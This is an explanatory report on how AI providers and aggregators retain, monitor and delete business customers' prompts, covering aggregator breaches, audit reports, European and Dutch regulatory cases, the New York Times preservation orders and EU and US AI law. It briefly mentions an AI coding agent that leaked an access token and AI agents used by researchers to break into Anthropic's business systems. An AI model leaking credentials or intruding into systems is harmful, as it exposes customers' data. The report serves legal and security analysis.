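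A ZDR setting at an aggregator is also different from a ZDR agreement with a model developer. The setting restricts requests to hosts that the aggregator lists as storing nothing. The customer usually has no contract with the host and may not know which host handled a request. The Frankfurt bank would be in a similar position if its software supplier used an aggregator. If the supplier bought directly from OpenAI, it would at least know who had made the promise.

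The test found a possible problem at one large American provider, which opened a secret web address more than two months after Dragos had sent it in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has to open web addresses to work, so the visit is not necessarily suspicious, but the delay means the address remained stored somewhere. Whether this broke a promise depends on that service's terms, and providers often exclude search features from zero data retention (ZDR).

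The results give no failure rate for any group of companies either. Three breaches would be a failure rate of 15% among 20 hosts but only 1.5% among 200. For direct contracts with the largest providers, the study is better evidence that outsiders can test some promises than that the providers keep them.

### OpenRouter removes providers

OpenRouter responded on 22 November, three days after Dragos published. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter removed three hosting providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models. Some of these endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, but OpenRouter included others as a precaution, so the figure does not show how many promises were broken.

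OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether hosts forward requests to other companies. An endpoint that lost its eligibility must now pass validation to regain it, which suggests OpenRouter had previously relied more on what hosts declared.

This is a form of private governance available to large buyers. A host that OpenRouter removes loses access to many customers at once, a threat no small software company could make. But outside researchers found the problems, and there is no sign that anyone had found them earlier through a customer's audit rights, a subprocessor notice or a compliance report.

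OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed by 1 December, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that attackers had entered. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) cites a post on X for the claim that the removed providers were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, but OpenRouter has not confirmed this. A business that uses one of them through another aggregator may therefore not know it has a reason to leave.

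Customers also have to choose the right setting. OpenRouter lets them restrict a request to zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints or exclude providers that may store data, but the default allows providers that may store data. Turning off training excludes only the providers that train on customers' data.

### The providers' explanations

Several companies have published their own accounts. The causes differ, and so does the protection that immediate deletion would have given.

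| Company | What happened | Requests affected | Would immediate deletion have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token, which let someone download stored samples of prompts | Requests to three models, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July | Yes, because the thief took stored data |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked the full security settings | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November | No, because the attacker could read requests during processing |
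| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | Some MiniMax requests; no dates given | Only if MiniMax had also deleted them |
| MiniMax | Security monitoring stored and opened web addresses | Some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests | Yes, if it had covered the security logs |

A thief searched Together AI's stored samples for passwords and keys, so the samples were valuable even though they were only part of the traffic. Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

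Phala's case is more troubling for customers who hope that better technology will replace trust. Miller reports that Phala runs models only inside trusted execution environments, yet one badly configured server undid their protection for more than two weeks.

Novita mistakenly routed prompts to MiniMax's service, which customers who had accepted Novita as a processor did not expect. Novita acknowledged that third parties might have read or stored the prompts. An accurate subprocessor list can't prevent a routing error, but customers can use it to recognise one as a breach.

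杨 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* that Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, also published a notice. It told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to replace it. This advice is useful for passwords, but not for information that can't be replaced, such as the confidential history of a law firm's client.

Aggregators can also leak data. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a separate leak in October 2026 at the aggregator 302.ai that exposed private AI chats and business documents.

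### Breaches through a provider's own vendors

Buying directly from a model provider avoids the aggregator but not the provider's own suppliers. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse visits to its API website. OpenAI's notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), listed the types of data affected, which were names and email addresses on API accounts, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The attacker did not get prompts, outputs, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing, because a criminal could use the details to impersonate OpenAI convincingly.

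Every company on OpenAI's April 2025 subprocessor list was still listed in July 2026, long after OpenAI had dropped Mixpanel, so Mixpanel was almost certainly not on the earlier list. Its omission did not necessarily breach the data processing agreement, because OpenAI probably held account details for its own purposes, as a controller.

The DPA's promise to report breaches without undue delay concerns data that OpenAI processes for the customer, so it probably did not cover this incident. OpenAI would instead have had a controller's duties under the GDPR, and Mixpanel, as its processor, would have had to notify it promptly. Mixpanel detected the attack on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI's customers had no contract with Mixpanel and could do nothing about the delay.

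Researchers carried out the intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. As eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the researchers had not reached conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the risk was and whether Cathedral followed the rules for such research.

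It is unclear whether the supplier of that software was on Anthropic's subprocessor list. Suppliers of payroll or internal messaging software normally are not listed, because they handle the company's own data. If the exposed contact details were Anthropic's own records, its 48-hour deadline for breach notices probably did not apply. If Anthropic held any of them on customers' behalf, for example in a support request, the deadline applied to those details and Anthropic was liable for its subprocessor's failures.

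Customers' prompts seem to have stayed safe in both incidents, which is some evidence that the companies keep prompts separate from ordinary business data. But a customer that reviews only the subprocessor list will miss many of the vendors that hold data identifying its employees.

### What a SOC 2 report tests

Most customers rely on audit reports instead of running a test like Dragos's. The most common in American business software is SOC 2, which follows criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm examines the controls a company uses to protect its systems, such as access permissions and staff training. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

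A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is much better evidence. If a company has a rule that it deletes logs after 30 days, a Type 1 auditor would examine how the deletion process is designed, and a Type 2 auditor would also check examples of it being carried out.

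Auditors usually test samples, which can miss a single failure. Suppose a host has 400 servers, one of which lacks the proper security settings, and the auditor picks 25 at random. The chance of missing the faulty server is 375 in 400, or about 94%. An automated check of every server would be more reliable, and the auditor could then test that check instead of sampling servers.

The company also decides which systems the report covers and describes the controls itself. It may leave out its suppliers' controls, which auditors call the carve-out method. A host's report could be accurate about its own servers but contain little about the cloud company it relies on. The Frankfurt bank should therefore check which services, suppliers and dates the report covers. It should also read which failures the auditor found, because a company can receive a SOC 2 report that lists exceptions.

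Canary tokens and audits find different problems. An auditor can discover that too many employees have access to prompts before anyone abuses that access, whereas a canary reveals nothing until someone triggers it. But a canary can expose an undisclosed reseller or an intruder that the company doesn't know about. A bank can put canaries in its own prompts, and Moore recommends that developers do so.

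A SOC 2 report, like a customer's own audit, contains little about misuse of the model, because its security criteria cover threats to the provider's systems and data, such as an intruder stealing prompts.

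## What regulators, public buyers and courts found

Regulators, governments and courts can demand documents that ordinary customers never see. Two European proceedings about Microsoft's office software and an American copyright case against OpenAI therefore offer unusually detailed evidence of how these contracts work. The European proceedings focused mainly on privacy, and the American case on evidence of copying.

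### The European Commission's use of Microsoft 365

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces data protection law within the EU's own institutions, under a separate regulation whose rules on processors closely follow Article 28 of the GDPR. In 2020, the EDPS found problems with the institutions' 2018 contract with Microsoft and recommended changes. The European Commission, which leads the negotiations for the other institutions, signed a new agreement on 7 May 2021. The EDPS opened a second investigation five days later because it saw signs that several of its most serious concerns remained.

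The new agreement was better in some ways. In its full decision, the EDPS (2024) welcomed the clearer description of Microsoft's duties as a processor and the detailed audit rights. But it found that the Commission had still broken the law in three main areas:

- The Commission had not specified clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft could collect for which purposes, so its instructions to Microsoft were too vague.
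- It had not established which data would go to which recipients in which countries outside Europe. The EDPB took a similarly strict view of subprocessor chains later that year, in Opinion 22/2024.
- It had not ensured that Microsoft and its subprocessors would disclose data only where EU law, or foreign law offering equivalent protection, required it.

The EDPS made these findings against the Commission rather than Microsoft because the Commission was the controller. According to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), the Commission had until 9 December 2024 to correct the problems. From that date, it had to stop sending data to Microsoft companies and subprocessors in countries without an adequacy decision (an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough). Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance* reported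 that the Commission and Microsoft both challenged the EDPS's decision in court.

The investigation also showed that Microsoft's logs can reveal what individuals do at work in extreme detail. Microsoft uses some of these logs for security, for example to detect when the same password is in use in two places at once. Microsoft explained that its software deletes names and other identifiers from logs or replaces them with codes. The EDPS still treated logs about individual users as personal data, partly because Microsoft sometimes needs to identify a person, such as during a security investigation.

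An AI provider that replaced users' names with codes in its abuse monitoring logs would probably get the same answer, at least if it could reverse the codes.

### What the Commission and Microsoft changed

The head of the EDPS closed the case in July 2025 and accepted that the Commission had corrected the infringements (Wiewiórowski, 2025, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*). The amended contract specifies the types of data, purposes, recipients and permitted countries. Its instructions bind both Microsoft and its subprocessors, and it has stricter rules on telling the Commission about demands for its data.

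Some changes went beyond the contract. Microsoft finished its EU Data Boundary and committed to placing more of the relevant staff and data centres in the EU. The Commission documented that transfers to countries without an adequacy decision had been small and occasional since December 2024. Other measures were scheduled but not yet in place when the case closed.

Pressure from the EDPS seems to be the main reason the Commission's agreement with Microsoft improved. The Commission was already a very large customer in 2021 and had the EDPS's recommendations, but it still signed an agreement with serious gaps. It amended the agreement in December 2023, two months after the EDPS held a hearing, and resolved the remaining problems after the EDPS set a deadline. The Commission's size probably helped it get Microsoft's cooperation, and a small company under the same order might not have got it.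 The order was not the only reason for the EU Data Boundary, which Microsoft was building for European customers generally.

In the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025), the regulator noted that it had not confirmed the Commission's compliance with rules outside the case. A contract cannot stop a foreign government from using its legal powers. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can’t protect European data* reports that Anton Carniaux, a director of Microsoft France, testified under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French permission.

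None of the reported changes concerned misuse of Microsoft's products. The case came closest to safety in its discussion of security logs, where the EDPS focused on whether Microsoft had clear purposes and instructions, not how well it detected attacks.

### Dutch public buyers negotiate over Copilot

SLM Rijk, a team at the Dutch Ministry of Justice, manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. SURF, an IT cooperative, does similar work for Dutch education and research. Both use data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which examine how a product could harm the people whose data it handles. The GDPR requires controllers to carry out a DPIA before high-risk processing.

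The government's contract with Microsoft was already stricter than a standard DPA. According to a government document in Law Insider's *Directie Informatievoorziening en Inkoop*, Microsoft may use personal data only for purposes that the government allows, such as delivering its services or keeping them secure. The government expressly refused permission for profiling, advertising, data analytics and market research aimed at new products. It also negotiated a right to audit and made similar arrangements with Amazon Web Services.

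The first assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in December 2024, found four high risks. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) attributes them mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency. People could not fully exercise their right to see data about themselves. Organisations could not ensure that Copilot handled personal data accurately, and they had too little control over the data Microsoft said it needed to run the product.

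PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risicos voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* reports that the assessors also concluded that Microsoft was processing some data outside the government's instructions, although the contract made it a processor. Even with unusually good terms, the government still had to investigate the product itself to find out whether Microsoft was following them.

At that point, Microsoft had made no concrete commitments to fix the problems, despite repeated contact and suggestions from SLM Rijk. The team advised that public bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully, though small, controlled pilots could continue. SURF also advised against using it for now, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

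Privacy Company assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot for SURF. No high risks remained by September 2025, after negotiations that began in January. The consultancy's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium risks and nine low ones. One medium risk is that Copilot may produce inaccurate or incomplete information about people. The other is that Microsoft keeps some usage data for 18 months, with users' names replaced by codes.

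Part of the problem in the original assessment was that nobody outside Microsoft knew how long it kept this data. The negotiators therefore seem to have obtained a definite but not short retention period. The latest reassessment left the advice and both medium risks unchanged, according to an update of 27 May 2026 by Microsoft's public sector lead in the Netherlands. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser defends the 18-month maximum as a general Microsoft policy that complies with the GDPR, and says the data does not include customers' own content.

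The buyers' size mattered more here than in the Commission's case, because no regulator had ordered Microsoft to change Copilot. SLM Rijk and SURF could advise a whole government and education system not to use the product, whereas a firm with 20 employees could only decline to buy it. The law still helped, since it required public bodies to assess the risks and gave them a reason to refuse. But after more than a year of talks, even a national government and its universities had not persuaded Microsoft to shorten the retention period.

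### Safety filters in the Dutch assessments

The assessments also covered two filters that Microsoft uses in Copilot. One blocks harmful content. The other, the Workplace Harms filter, helps prevent the model from judging employees based on workplace communications. It might apply if a manager asked Copilot to read a team's emails and name the least committed member.

Kimmijser says that Microsoft introduced the workplace filter in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees. If so, people outside the contract between Microsoft and the employer influenced what an AI product will do, a better result for outsiders than the theory of private contracts predicts. Much of that influence probably came from the law, because works councils in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands have legal rights over systems that monitor staff.

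The Dutch assessors at Privacy Company were less satisfied with the filters. They kept the two risks at medium partly because customers had too little information about the filters and could not disable or adjust them. Their concern was probably accuracy, since a filter can remove part of an answer about someone and make the rest misleading. For instance, a university investigating a harassment complaint might receive a summary that omits the most serious messages.

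This is a reasonable objection, but a setting that turned off the harmful content filter could also make misuse easier. The buyers asked for more control over a safety measure, and Microsoft had not given it to them as of the September 2025 assessment. A privacy assessment can therefore lead buyers to challenge a safety practice even when neither side is negotiating about misuse.

SLM Rijk also tried to assess Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy. It stopped before finishing because the method did not suit a general-purpose AI system, and it planned to seek guidance from bodies including the EU's AI Office. Public buyers in 2024 had a well-developed method for finding privacy risks but not other harms, which may partly explain why the negotiations focused on privacy.

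### Whether other customers benefited

Negotiated terms tend to reach fewer customers than product changes do. According to the EDPS, the Commission made its improved terms available to other EU institutions that buy Microsoft 365 under the same agreement. Private companies have no right to those terms. By contrast, customers across the EU can benefit from Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, and the company's 18-month limit on diagnostic data applies to Microsoft 365 generally.

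Other organisations can use the published findings. The *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025) from IBD, the information security service for Dutch municipalities, draws on the government's assessment. It advises municipalities to limit unnecessary storage because it was unclear how long Microsoft kept prompts and answers. The EDPS used earlier Dutch reports as evidence in the Commission's case because the reports covered similar products, data flows and contracts.

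Each controller is still responsible for its own assessment. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a separate Copilot assessment by the Danish state agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is 245 pages long. Few small companies could produce anything similar. Microsoft reduces the work by offering public and business customers templates for a Copilot assessment, but the templates rely on Microsoft's own documentation. The Dutch assessors found the most serious problems where that documentation was incomplete.

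### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of whether it reproduced their articles, and they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those answers. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete.

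On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, because the company still had not said whether it would preserve them without an order. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The court refused to narrow the order a few days later, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, and a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June.

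OpenAI's chief operating officer explained which customers the order affected. Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, gives these categories:

| Customer | Covered by the order? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted |
| ChatGPT Team, for smaller organisations | Yes | OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted |
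| API without zero data retention (ZDR) | Yes | OpenAI kept content beyond the usual 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Normal deletion continued |
| API with ZDR | No | OpenAI had no stored content to preserve |

The order did not affect Enterprise or zero data retention (ZDR) customers, but for different reasons. OpenAI stored Enterprise customers' chats, but the court clarified on 27 May that its order excluded them. Another judge could decide otherwise in another case. ZDR customers did not depend on the judge's decision in the same way, because the relevant records did not exist.

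The order applied to smaller business customers as well as consumers. If the Frankfurt bank's software supplier used OpenAI's API with the default settings, OpenAI would have had to keep the bank's prompts for a lawsuit that involved neither the bank nor the supplier. Since OpenAI normally deletes API logs after 30 days, the order would have covered prompts sent as early as mid-April, a month before the judge signed it.

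The newspapers and OpenAI later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. That exception might not help a European bank whose supplier sent its requests from an American server.

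OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to dozens of listed domains, wherever the users were. Most of these appear to be news sites. A business on the list could therefore have an ordinary retention term that OpenAI was not free to follow.

### Why a contract cannot promise deletion

A legal hold is a duty to preserve possible evidence for a lawsuit. In the United States, it can arise once a company reasonably expects to be sued, even without a court order, and a court can punish a company that fails to preserve the evidence. A contract between OpenAI and a customer binds only the two of them, so its deletion clause does not override this duty. Otherwise, any company could arrange by contract to destroy evidence against itself.

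Providers therefore make an exception for legal requirements. OpenAI's 30-day limit on API logs included such an exception, so a customer whose data fell under the order would have had little basis to claim a breach of contract.

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, an American court order is not a valid reason to keep personal data after a service ends. If a European customer left during those months, OpenAI could have found it difficult to obey both the court and a strict reading of the GDPR. The later exception for European data removed most of this conflict.

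Zero data retention (ZDR) offers stronger protection because a legal hold normally covers only records that a company has. When an order arrives, a provider with 30-day retention must keep the month of prompts it already has and all later ones. A provider that discards each prompt after answering has no comparable records to hand over.

Courts can still reach whatever a provider stores under the exceptions to ZDR, such as flagged content or files that a feature needs. In 2007, a federal court in California went further and ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to preserve log data that had existed only in its servers' temporary memory. A court could conceivably make a similar order against an AI provider, although it would have to justify the burden. The customer may also have copies. A bank that stores weeks of prompts in its own cloud account for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards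 (EFS) might have to preserve and produce them in its own lawsuits.

The preserved chats did not help OpenAI detect misuse. Lightcap says OpenAI stored them separately, only a small legal and security team could open them, and OpenAI could use them only to meet legal obligations. Longer retention improves safety monitoring only if the people and systems that do the monitoring are allowed to use the records.

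The order may even have weakened monitoring indirectly. The programmer Simon Willison predicted that paying API customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reports, without giving figures, that organisations were hurrying to adopt ZDR agreements. Each customer that adopted one left OpenAI with fewer records to search for misuse.

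### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The other side can read preserved data only under a separate production order. Wang issued one on 7 November 2025 for 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider it in December because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of those details and the court's confidentiality order. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

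The court rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs and produce only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Most of the people whose chats were in the sample had therefore probably never asked about a news article. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the 20 million it had to produce were roughly one in 1,000 or fewer.

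Removing names and account details does not remove everything that could identify someone. For example, a lawyer's description of an unusual merger might reveal the client. The judges relied on the confidentiality order to deal with such risks. A customer's contract with OpenAI could not have prevented the disclosure.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop its models from repeating protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports the newspapers' allegation that OpenAI introduced a filter to detect and record such repetition soon after they sued. If the lawsuit prompted the filter, it changed what the models would produce, which goes beyond what the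 privacy proceedings in Europe sought. But the filter protects copyright owners, and there is no sign that the case changed how OpenAI looks for cyberattacks or other dangerous misuse.

In July 2026, the newspapers also asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and concealing its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A penalty for deletion could encourage other AI companies to keep more data whenever they expect a lawsuit, regardless of their standard retention periods. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

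## What public law requires of monitoring and retention

The main European and American laws on advanced AI do not expressly require a provider to keep business customers' prompts and search them for misuse. They require developers to manage serious risks and report serious incidents, but mostly let them choose their methods. Privacy law limits storage, and rules for banks and hospitals set some of the terms in their contracts with suppliers. The strictest duty about content concerns images of child sexual abuse.

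### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of Article 55, these providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect their models against cyberattack. None of these duties mentions prompts or retention periods.

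Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

Two of the Code's measures bear on abuse monitoring. The text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, shows how much choice they leave:

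- Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information about a model after its release. They must take into account 11 example methods, one of which is "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs. Others are user feedback and rewards for people who report flaws.
- Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and robust against people who try to defeat them. Monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs is one of eight examples.

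A signatory could therefore argue that it complies without storing any prompts. The argument would be weaker for a model that can help with cyberattacks, because OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that checking each interaction separately misses some serious misuse. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could ask either company why the remaining risk is acceptable when such a model is offered with zero data retention (ZDR). The companies might answer that they approve each ZDR customer, or cite Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). No public decision appears to settle the question.

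The AI Office can find out more than a customer can. By the time each model is released, signatories must give the Office a normally unredacted report that describes every safety mitigation and its limitations. If monitoring works less well for ZDR customers, that seems to belong in the report. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office had held technical talks with providers for a year before that, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover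 of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### Reporting an attack after the logs have gone

The Code gives people outside the contract a safeguard that the standard DPAs lack by requiring providers to report serious harm to the authorities. After learning of its model's role in the harm, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death. An attack that permanently disabled a hospital's systems could fall under the two-day limit.

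But the deadline depends on what the provider knows. Suppose a criminal uses a model to prepare the attack, the hospital discovers it 45 days later, and police trace it to the model after another two weeks. Under a 30-day retention term, the provider has already deleted any prompts that its classifiers did not flag, but it must still report within days of hearing from the police. The final report is supposed to include a root cause analysis with the attacker's inputs. The Code requires this only "to the best of their knowledge", so the provider could record that it no longer had the prompts.

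In a recital explaining the Code's purpose, Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information may disappear before a provider learns of an incident, so providers need to track it beforehand. This is the closest the European rules come to an argument for retention. But the recital justifies having "processes and measures" and does not specify what to store or for how long.

Once a provider has gathered information about an incident, the Code requires it to keep the documentation for at least five years. That is longer than Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged content. The AI Act itself requires providers to document serious incidents, but the five-year period comes from the Code, which is voluntary, so a customer could argue that it does not override the deletion duty in Article 28 of the GDPR.

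### Log-keeping for high-risk systems

The AI Act contains an explicit duty to keep logs, though for a different purpose. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

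These duties do not apply yet. The amendment that postponed them, contained in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. The EU's official text attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it can continue without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

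The rules may never apply to the Frankfurt bank's assistant if it only summarises loan files, but if it scores applicants, the bank and its software supplier will have to keep logs for six months. This need not conflict with a zero data retention agreement with the model provider, because the duty falls on the companies that supply and use the whole system. The bank could keep the logs in its own account while OpenAI stored nothing.

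The logs may also be of little use for finding misuse. The law requires a record of events that shows how the system worked, for instance whether it began to reject applicants wrongly, and that record need not contain the full prompt.

The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers over systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chat assistant from a model developer. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine data and copy records. They could probably copy stored prompts relevant to an investigation, but under ZDR the company would normally not have stored any.

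### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not require developers to monitor or store prompts.

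Its definitions also exclude most of the misuse that abuse monitoring is meant to find. A catastrophic risk involves the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted "with no meaningful human oversight". An attack on a hospital in which a criminal directed the model step by step would probably fall outside the definition, even if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 patients.

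Senate Bill 53 could still affect monitoring, because a large developer must comply with its own published framework, including any practices it adopted voluntarily. If a developer wrote that it keeps prompts for 30 days to detect cyberattacks, and then didn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer could change the framework instead, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

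New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes it as closer to California's law than the earlier text was. The December 2025 version required developers to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The 72-hour deadline probably survived the amendment.

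An incident report under the RAISE Act needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI, which publishes insurance reference material, says that private parties cannot sue under the act. The hospital therefore could not use the act to obtain logs or compensation.

New York's rules may become more detailed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority. Illinois has enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

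### The duty to report child abuse images

American federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. The centre passes reports to the police. A provider must preserve what it reported for one year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined $850,000, or $1 million for a repeated failure.

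The duty to report overrides a provider's promise to delete the material it must report, which is why OpenAI makes an exception to zero data retention (ZDR) for flagged images. But the statute expressly does not require providers to search for such material, so OpenAI chooses to scan uploaded images, and a provider that never scanned might have nothing to report.

Even so, this is the clearest case of a law imposing requirements that customers cannot negotiate away by contract. It specifies what to report, who receives the report and how long the evidence must be kept. Extending the model to cyberattacks would be difficult because an attacker's question about a software flaw, unlike most illegal images, often cannot be recognised on its own. A broad duty to report suspicious technical questions could produce mostly false alarms.

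The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act bans AI systems that foreseeably generate child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, unless they have reasonable and adequate safety measures. Those measures must account for foreseeable misuse and correct observed or reported misuse. A provider would find that hard without examining at least some of its system's output, though it might not need to store it.

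### Limits on storage

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The article sets no fixed period, so a provider must be able to explain why it needs to keep prompts for 30 days, or flagged prompts for two years, to investigate misuse. Two years is probably easier to defend for flagged prompts than for all prompts. Serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

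The AI Act does not relax these limits; the 2026 amendment confirms that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. The Act also gives providers only limited help in establishing a legal basis for monitoring. The GDPR permits processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, but it is hard to argue that providers are legally obliged to log prompts when logging is an example in a voluntary code. A provider acting as a controller would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against the interests of the people whose data it processes.

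The main restriction in American health care is the "business associate agreement", a contract that HIPAA requires a hospital to sign with any company that handles patient data on its behalf. The agreement must limit how the company uses the data, bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and require it to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. The company must also open its records to the federal health department. A hospital needs an agreement even with a cloud company that stores only encrypted patient data and has no key, because the department still treats that company as a business associate.

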